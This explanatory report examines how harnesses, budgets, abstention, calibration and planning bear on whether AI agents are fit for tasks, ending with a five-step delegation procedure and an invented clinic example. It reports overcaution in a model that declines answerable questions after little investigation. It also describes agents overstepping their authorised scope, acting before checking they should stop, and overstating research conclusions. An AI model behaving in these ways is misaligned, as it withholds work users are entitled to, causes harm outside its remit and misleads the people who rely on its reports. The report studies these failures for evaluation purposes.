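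Stored instructions are harder to classify, partly because developers call them "skills". *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes files that explain, for example, how to find out why a program won't build. The model gets a short list of these files and loads one when it needs it. The files are resources, like an apprentice's manual, and the model's own skill is picking the right file and following it. A developer could instead train the model on the same procedure, and users might notice no difference unless someone deleted the file, which the trained model wouldn't need.

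### Two harnesses for the same games

The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must discover each game's rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

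| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Approximate cost: Standard | Approximate cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

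Extra spending cannot explain the higher scores, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. These scores do not separate the effects of the two added features. But the gap was still 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of long conversations probably accounts for much of it.

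OpenAI had described the problem in July, after its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn and eventually could no longer see its early moves. With both settings enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

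OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products. It says the Standard harness removes something the models have learned to rely on. ARC Prize nevertheless treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure, because every company's models get the same minimal interface. This interface provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it.

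Identical conditions can still favour some models, just as an exam in English favours native speakers. But if each company supplies its own harness, nobody can tell from the scores whether one company has the better model or the better harness. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter score is more useful for predicting the performance a customer with the same features will get.

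OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. TNW says that many reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Astra is therefore much better than Sol at these games, but 37 points of the reported 92-point gap come from the change of harness.

### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős, the test with the 476,000 papers, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with the same tools and $300 limit. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

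Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra make further attempts, and it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's benchmark run, which solved two. These figures don't show how the number of proofs increases with budget, because the researchers also raised the limits, varied the harness and repeated some problems more often than others. Some of the money also went on solving the same two conjectures again.

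The $300 limit excluded solutions within Astra's reach. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617. Astra found the $405 solution during the benchmark run itself. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of a cheaper model, and attempts could cost about $550 before they stopped. Adamczewski and Bloom later removed this solution from the score. With a $500 limit, the same run would have scored three solutions instead of two.

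The cost of solving a single problem also varied. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The table shows how many of these attempts finished within a given cost.

| Amount spent per attempt | Problem 74 (6 attempts) | Problem 126 (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 2 | 0 |
| Up to $200 | 4 | 2 |
| Up to $300 | 6 | 4 |

A real limit of $100 might give a different result, because the model could see its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly. Even so, no single sum is "enough" for problem 74. A larger budget makes success more likely, and a trustor has to decide what chance of success is acceptable.

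Money can also buy repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Astra solved two of the conjectures in one of three attempts each. If its chance of success on each attempt was one third, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. If the chance was one in a thousand, that would fall to 0.3%. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. Retries also help only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Lean can check proofs, but no program can check a business report as reliably.

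Some of the budget pays for writing proofs in Lean, which can be harder than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A mathematician who accepts ordinary proofs might therefore get more for $300 than the benchmark suggests. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve in August were therefore solvable, but the count does not show whether better models or larger budgets were responsible for the later solutions.

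### Many models and many harnesses

Both examples so far mainly concern one model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left a model's accuracy the same or lowered it. On one web browsing benchmark, a system that cost $1,577 to test and one that cost $171 differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. The systems used different models as well as different harnesses, so the harness alone does not explain the ninefold difference in cost. On that benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with the other.

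Kapoor and colleagues also found that in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused the failures, but a trustor who sees only the score may blame the model for a failure that its environment caused. The models in this study are now old, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard has only two harnesses for each benchmark.

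*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses using ten newer models on 274 general work tasks. The table gives the mean scores, out of 100, for four of these models.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
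| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 25.9 (Goose) | 39.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B with its best harness did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with its worst harness. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses, and no harness was best for every model. More expensive harnesses were not always better. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

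Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Liu and Han measured the effect of chance by running seven models in three harnesses and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult programming tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of the outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

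They did find some real harness effects, but in opposite directions. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, but 14 points above one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult set. Part of the Qwen deficit may come from a small design choice. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not.

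Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which ones researchers compare. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports the opposite for 100 programming tasks, with harnesses causing 7.8 times as much variance as models. But the models in that study scored within five points of one another in any given harness, so even a moderate difference between harnesses looks large by comparison.

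### Why "present or absent" is not enough

Leeftink and colleagues allow a resource to be recorded either as present or absent, or as a value from 0 to 1. The first option clearly fails for a computing budget, because all five models on FrontierMath Erdős had $300 per problem but only Astra produced proofs. A value from 0 to 1 could distinguish $300 from $600, but the right threshold would still depend on the model's skill. For problem 74, $300 was enough for Astra in every attempt, while each of the other models spent the same amount and found nothing.

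The skill needed to use a resource also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared a simple and an elaborate harness across ten models. The elaborate harness mainly helped weaker models when the task was to repair known kinds of fault, but only the more capable models could make good use of it in open-ended work, such as writing a whole program.

A threshold also fails to account for the harm that extra resources can do. Hu and colleagues found that compressing the context and adding general-purpose subagents could make results worse when a model had to write a whole program. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which they could not have done without access to a card. A trustor therefore has to find out how well a particular model does with its particular resources, rather than score resources separately and assume that a surplus is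 safe.

A test score measures a model together with the resources it had. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another test on open problems that allows web search, four runs per problem and up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output per run. A result on that test may not hold for the same model with $300 and no internet access. A firm whose system will have different resources, better or worse, needs its own evidence.

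The same applies when a system changes after a firm adopts it. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular coding harnesses release more than two versions a day. Over 35 consecutive releases, one harness's performance with a fixed model did not improve significantly, but its token use nearly doubled. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without telling customers, so a firm that has changed nothing may be running a different system from the one it tested.

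## Can AI systems judge the scope of a task, know their limits and plan?

A system with good tools and a generous budget can still do the wrong job, take on one it can't do, or carry out sensible steps in an order that won't work. Someone who leaves an AI agent to work alone for a day relies on it to avoid these mistakes.

### Noticing that something is missing

A vet has prescribed a dog prednisone at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The chatbot should ask what the dog weighs. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with over 35,000 questions that nobody can properly answer as they stand. Some lack a fact, such as the dog's weight, or leave it unclear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, ask about matters of opinion or recent events, or have no known answer. Some are ordinary mathematics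 and science problems with everything except the final question deleted.

The 20 models in the test often answered anyway. Model size made little difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model was no better at declining to answer than one with a fiftieth as many parameters. Training models to reason step by step, which had greatly improved their mathematics, made them decline 24% less often on average. These models often made up the missing fact, even when their written reasoning included doubts.

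*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If so, they have the necessary knowledge of the task but don't act on it. Training may cause this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites theoretical work that traces such errors to rewards that favour guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know".

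If a chatbot doesn't ask a question it should have asked, it gives a wrong answer, but an agent can do damage before it notices the problem. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and only then reports that it can't do what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*.

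The test consists of 263 pairs of tasks. An agent can and should do one task in each pair. The other is identical except for a single change that means the agent should not act, such as a missing detail, a broken tool, or two records that disagree about which version of a document is approved. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

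The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 models handled fewer than half. An agent fails a pair if it acts when it should have stopped or if it fails the task it should have done, so failures to stop may account for only some of the pairs Gemini got wrong. A computer program generated all the tasks, but three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to stop was largely independent of the ability to do tasks, so a high general score is poor evidence that an agent will notice when it should not act.

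Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and decline questions that can be answered. *EarthRecord* (2026) ran agents three times on each question about four decades of satellite images, including 12 questions that the evidence could not settle. GPT-6 Astra correctly declined those 12 in all 36 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35. But on questions that required recognising something, Astra declined in 38.8% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly in all three.

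Astra may have been unable to answer some questions that Opus could. But when it declined, it had typically used only two tools and had usually not looked at an image, so it had little basis for deciding whether it could answer. Declining after so little investigation avoids wrong answers, but it isn't a good way to judge which questions are within one's ability.

### Asking the right question

Often an agent should ask for more information instead of acting or refusing. *Abstain-R1* distinguishes models that only decline from those that also identify the missing information. A chatbot that asks for a dog's breed when it needs a different detail has detected that information is missing but misidentified it.

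Software developers depend on this ability because clients rarely specify everything they need. *ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents by removing the goal or a necessary condition from a clearly described task, so the researchers know what the agent should ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives an agent incomplete requirements and lets it question a simulated client before it starts programming, but provides no guidance after that. It scores how well the agent understood the requirements separately from whether the software works, which distinguishes agents that misunderstand the job from those that program badly.

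*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three coding agents established before writing code with a list of what they needed to establish. All three covered the purpose and scope of the change best and were weaker on technical details that the user had not mentioned. Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points about how the existing code was organised, and Codex 42.0%. In this test, the agents usually understood what the user wanted but missed some conditions that the existing program imposed. However, an agent might respect a condition without writing it down, so these figures may understate what the agents took into account.

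### Seeing the limit and crossing it

An agent may know the scope of a task and still exceed it. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy one folder and it deletes files from another. It may have misread the instruction and so not known the task's scope. But it may also have understood the instruction and deleted the files anyway to free more space, which resembles a failure of integrity. A clearer instruction would not prevent that, but removing the agent's access to the other folder would.

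The deleted files look the same in both cases. A user can learn more by asking the agent beforehand which folders the task covers. If it answers correctly and then deletes files elsewhere, it is less likely to have misread the task, although it may have lost track of the instruction. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

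### What calibration measures

A system that understands a task may still misjudge whether it can do it. Philosophers such as Jones and Hawley treat knowing one's limits as part of being trustworthy, and researchers can measure a simple form of this by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results. A model that states 80% confidence on each of many tasks and completes 80% of them is well calibrated.

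A model can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell easy tasks from hopeless ones. For example, if it completes five of ten tasks and reports 50% confidence on each, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't indicate which tasks it will complete. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates calibration from *discrimination*, which is how well a model's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

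| | Confidence on the 5 successes | Confidence on the 5 failures | Average confidence | Actual success rate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | .5 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose tasks for it. Model B is overconfident by 30 percentage points, but a user who knows this can give it only the tasks on which its confidence is above 80%, and it will complete them all. AUROC, the chance that a success gets higher confidence than a failure, measures only discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and here it is the same for both models despite their differences.

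Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, on which the models were poorly calibrated.

### Predicting success before starting

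A multiple-choice question shows the model the possible answers, but someone deciding whether to delegate a job needs a prediction before any work exists. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

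In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that each had an even chance of being one the model could do. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, and a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

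By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half. Its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. It already had some of this ability, but it helped little while the model accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success. A model that estimates an 80% chance of success should accept a contract because its expected gain is 60 cents. But if the true chance is 50%, its average gain will be zero. Correcting the estimate would therefore help more than telling the model to weigh risks more carefully.

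A third experiment tested whether models judge their chances better once they have started a task. Ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose on those that failed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

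Agents also remain overconfident after they finish the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged whether their completed work was correct. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs in the work generally gave the best calibration, but it only reduced their overconfidence.

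*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models could predict features of their own responses. When asked to write a question they would be unable to answer, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. None asked, for instance, when the question had been written.

Better training may help agents predict their own failures. The title of *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents doing long research tasks, states that early uncertainty cannot predict failure, but the study tested established measures of uncertainty that were not designed for this purpose. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trained agents on whether each attempt eventually succeeded, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. A user could then stop a failing attempt before paying for the rest of it. But an agent trained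 to predict its failures in one environment may be less accurate in another, as the models of 2022 were.

### Five reasons for a machine to doubt itself

A single confidence figure does not explain why a system might fail, so Israelsen, Ahmed and their co-authors want machines to report the reasons too. They designed their framework, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, mainly for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each result.

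Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a self-driving lorry that delivers doughnuts. It has to reach its destination without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts, and roadside sensors give it some idea of where the gang is. A human supervisor can cancel the trip before it starts, and the framework gives the supervisor five indicators.

| Indicator | What it assesses | What would lower it for the lorry |
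|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the system has understood what the user wants | An error in turning the supervisor's wishes into rewards |
| Model quality | Whether its model of the world is accurate enough | A model that divides time and space too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Whether its method finds good enough plans | Time to consider only a few possible routes |
| Expected outcome | Whether the plan is likely to give an acceptable result | A tighter deadline or an extra stop far from the destination |
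| Past experience | How similar tasks have gone before | Earlier failures on the same roads |

As with the three couriers, the remedy depends on which value is low. More computing time may help if the solver is weak, but not if the lorry has misinterpreted the supervisor's instructions. The first indicator concerns the task's scope and the third planning, so the framework combines all three abilities in one assessment of the system's limits.

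To calculate the outcome indicator, the lorry simulates the trip many times and adds up its reward in each simulation. It gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for every step on the road. The supervisor sets a standard, *z*\*, which is the lowest acceptable total. With a standard of 0, the lorry has to arrive within ten steps. If *U* is the average amount by which the results exceed the standard (counting 0 for results below it), and *L* is the average amount by which they fall short (counting 0 for results above it), the indicator in its simplest form is

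(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

It runs from −1, when every simulation falls short, to 1, when every simulation does better than the standard.

Suppose the lorry arrives after four steps in 60% of simulations, for a total of 600, and the gang catches it after two steps in the other 40%, for a total of −1,200. Then *U* is 0.6 × 600 = 360 and *L* is 0.4 × 1,200 = 480, so the indicator is −120/840, or −0.14. The table compares this with two imaginary alternatives.

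| Share of trips that arrive | Standard | *U* | *L* | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (ten steps) | 360 | 480 | −0.14 |
| 80% | 0 (ten steps) | 480 | 240 | 0.33 |
| 60% | −200 (12 steps) | 480 | 400 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the lorry succeeds more often than it fails, but its confidence value is slightly negative because a theft loses more than a delivery gains. If the supervisor allows 12 steps, the value is positive for the same lorry on the same roads. The indicator therefore measures competence relative to someone's standard, much like a threshold, but it also reflects how far the results lie above or below that standard.

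Israelsen and colleagues simulated a typical trip 10,000 times, giving the lorry the best possible plan. The gang caught it slightly more often than not, so the indicator was below zero. The roads and starting positions left too few ways to escape, so better planning could not have helped. On a network with several escape routes, the lorry's confidence was much higher.

One drawback is that very different risks can produce the same indicator value. An even chance of gaining or losing 5 points gives 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 500. The simulations also depend on the accuracy of the lorry's model of the gang. The model-quality indicator should reveal a bad model, but Israelsen and colleagues have so far worked out calculations only for expected outcome and solver quality. A language model is even harder to assess this way, because it has no explicit list of situations,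 probabilities and rewards to simulate. Its stated confidence is also text it has generated, and may be wrong for the same reasons as its answers.

### How a computer checks a plan

Researchers can test planning more strictly than self-knowledge, because a program can check a plan without judging whether it sounds sensible. They describe the task in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and what it changes. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The checker starts from the initial situation and goes through the actions in order, testing whether each action's requirements are met and then updating the situation. After the last action, it tests whether the goal has been met.

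Suppose a van and a wardrobe are at a depot, and the goal is to have the wardrobe at a customer's house. Loading requires the van and the wardrobe to be in the same place. A model proposes driving to the house, loading the wardrobe and unloading it. The checker accepts the drive but rejects the plan at the second step, because the wardrobe is still at the depot. If the model had proposed only loading the wardrobe and driving to the house, every step would have been possible, but the plan would have failed the final test because the wardrobe would still be in the van.

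*PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, brought such tests to language models. Many of its tasks involve rearranging stacks of blocks. These tasks use at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, but early models failed at them. Kambhampati became the best-known sceptic about planning by language models. His group evaluated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where LRM stands for "large reasoning model".

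Sceptics object that language models match patterns in text. On this view, the models have read many plans and can write something that looks like one, but they don't work out what each step makes possible. A good test is to replace every meaningful name in a planning problem with a random string, so that "load wardrobe" becomes something like "xq7 b43". The structure of the problem stays the same, so a conventional planning program does exactly as well as before, but a system that relies on familiar words should fail.

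In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran this test on 360 new tasks, much harder than those in PlanBench. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The table also includes two conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes for each task.

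| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

The objection fits GPT-4.1 well, since the model solved no tasks once the familiar words were removed. GPT-5 also solved about a quarter fewer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, and still solved about as many as Scorpion Maidu, which had won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

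Gemini gained no obvious advantage from recognising well-known puzzles behind the random names. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it regularly recognised the puzzles in four of the eight kinds of task and never did in the other four. With random names, it had a net loss of seven successes on the four kinds it recognised and lost only seven in total on the four it didn't. The claim that language models cannot plan at all is therefore out of date, at least for tasks with a complete formal description.

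Some of the sceptics' concerns remain. A language model may return an invalid plan, which conventional planners never do, so somebody has to check its plans. Language models also use far more computing power than conventional planners, and their performance is uneven. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether models could find a valid plan, and conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest one.

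These tests also make planning easier in one respect, because the formal description gives the planner every possible action and the exact goal. Outside these tests, planners have to work out much of this themselves. The benchmark that measured clarification in coding agents also measured how much of a suitable plan each agent had formed. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to change the program and 64.5% of those about how to change it, but only 41.6% of those about what to preserve and how to check the result. Codex and OpenCode scored lower, with the same pattern.

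### When the task takes hours or days

Long tasks require all three abilities at once, and AI agents are much less reliable at them than their headline results suggest. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so it completed about half of the tasks that take people that long. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A firm that needs four successes out of five would therefore need to give it tasks less than a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

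Small risks that add up over many steps explain only part of this gap. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure is less than a third of that. The rest of the gap is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for the model, so it fails at some short ones and completes some very long ones. The gap would matter less if the model could predict which tasks it would fail, but the experiments on self-prediction give little reason to rely on such predictions.

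Applying METR's formula to the two horizons gives task lengths of about seven minutes for 90% reliability and two minutes for 95%. These figures are rough because they extend the curve to very short tasks, where a few faulty tests could change the result considerably.

METR's tasks have results that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines work in which deciding what counts as a good result is part of the job. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. Both papers were unpublished, so the model could not look up the answers. It worked on each question for six days in the OpenClaw harness, with $3,000 for running the model, plus additional computing power for experiments. Researchers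 who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and researchers had to step in only for matters such as a bug in the harness and a deadline extension. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, unclear writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. For example, the second agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings, without success, and concluded that no such method would help, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

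Poor planning contributed to these failures. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had 110 hours left. Both could make plans and correct small errors, but neither started over when its whole approach was failing.

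The agents' reviews of their own drafts never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing programs. This weakness differs from overconfidence, because the agents judged their work fairly accurately but did not use that judgement to change course. However, Kirgis and colleagues cannot be sure how discerning the reviews were, since a program that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

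Both agents also misjudged their resources and lost track of the task's rules. They spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected it. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified the papers. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost instructions when the harness compressed their long records of earlier work. If so, an agent that understands a task's scope at the start can lose track of it a few days later.

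To check whether the harness was responsible, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It made many of the same mistakes but, unlike Opus, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find better data than Opus.

Two projects are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced both of the models involved. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, some of whose leaders are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, outsiders can check the faults they named, such as artificial data and a broken page limit, and the researchers have published the reviews, along with logs for one of the two projects. The study's design may also have encouraged one fault, the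 second agent's claim that no answer existed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

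## How could these distinctions show whether an AI system is fit for a task?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied handled the engineering well but chose their approaches badly. A research group could let such an agent run experiments while its researchers choose the approach. To divide work like this, a trustor has to judge *fitness for a task*, which is whether a particular system, with the resources it will have in use, meets the task's requirements. Assessing skills, knowledge, planning and resources separately helps because a system that falls short in one may need only one change.

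### A procedure in five steps

A trustor could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the task into sub-plans, each with a result that somebody can check.
2. For each sub-plan, write down the resources, knowledge, planning and skill it needs, and the worst result that would be acceptable.
3. Test the system against each requirement, with the same version, harness, access and budget as in real use.
4. Compare the results with the requirements, and find out which component causes each shortfall.
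5. Choose a remedy for that component, then test again.

The comparison in step 4 comes from Leeftink and colleagues. For step 1, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a rule they call *contract-first decomposition* in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Whoever delegates a task keeps splitting it until available methods, such as automatic tests, can verify the result of every part. They also list features of a task that bear on how strict the requirements should be, including how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it.

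Some tests reveal more than others about the cause of a failure. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define an *assurance* as anything about an intelligent machine that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. A *component* assurance comes from one of the machine's capabilities, such as planning, and a *composite* one from several at once. A rehearsal of a whole job gives a composite assurance. A successful rehearsal is good reason for confidence, but the trustor may not know what to fix after a failed one.

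No known study tests whether people who follow all five steps delegate better than people who only try a system out. The proposals by Leeftink and colleagues and by Tomašev and colleagues are also theoretical. The case for the procedure therefore depends on evidence about its parts and on whether it gives sensible answers in examples.

### A clinic's appointment records

Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to move 40,000 appointment records from its old booking program to a new one. The manager divides the job into seven sub-plans and tests the agent on a copy of the records. The figures in this example are invented.

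| Sub-plan | Requirement | Evidence (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the old records | Access to the old program | The agent has no login | Grant access, for reading only |
| Translate the clinic's appointment codes | Every code right | 41 of 50 codes right without help, 50 of 50 with the clinic's list | Supply the list |
| Tidy the records | Remove exact duplicates and nothing else | In 3 of 10 trials, the agent also removed cancelled appointments, which the clinic must keep | Narrow the scope: copy everything, remove nothing |
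| Convert and load the records | At most 1 record in 1,000 wrong | No errors in 3,000 records | Accept |
| Schedule the switch | No bookings lost | Bookings lost in 4 of 10 rehearsals, but in none of 10 when the manager supplied the order of steps | Provide the plan |
| Match appointments with patients' files | At most 5 appointments under the wrong patient | 194 of 200 doubtful cases right | Add human review |
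| Delete the old records | No deletion before the copy is complete | 8 of 8 trials correct, but a mistake would be permanent | Refuse, and leave it to a person |

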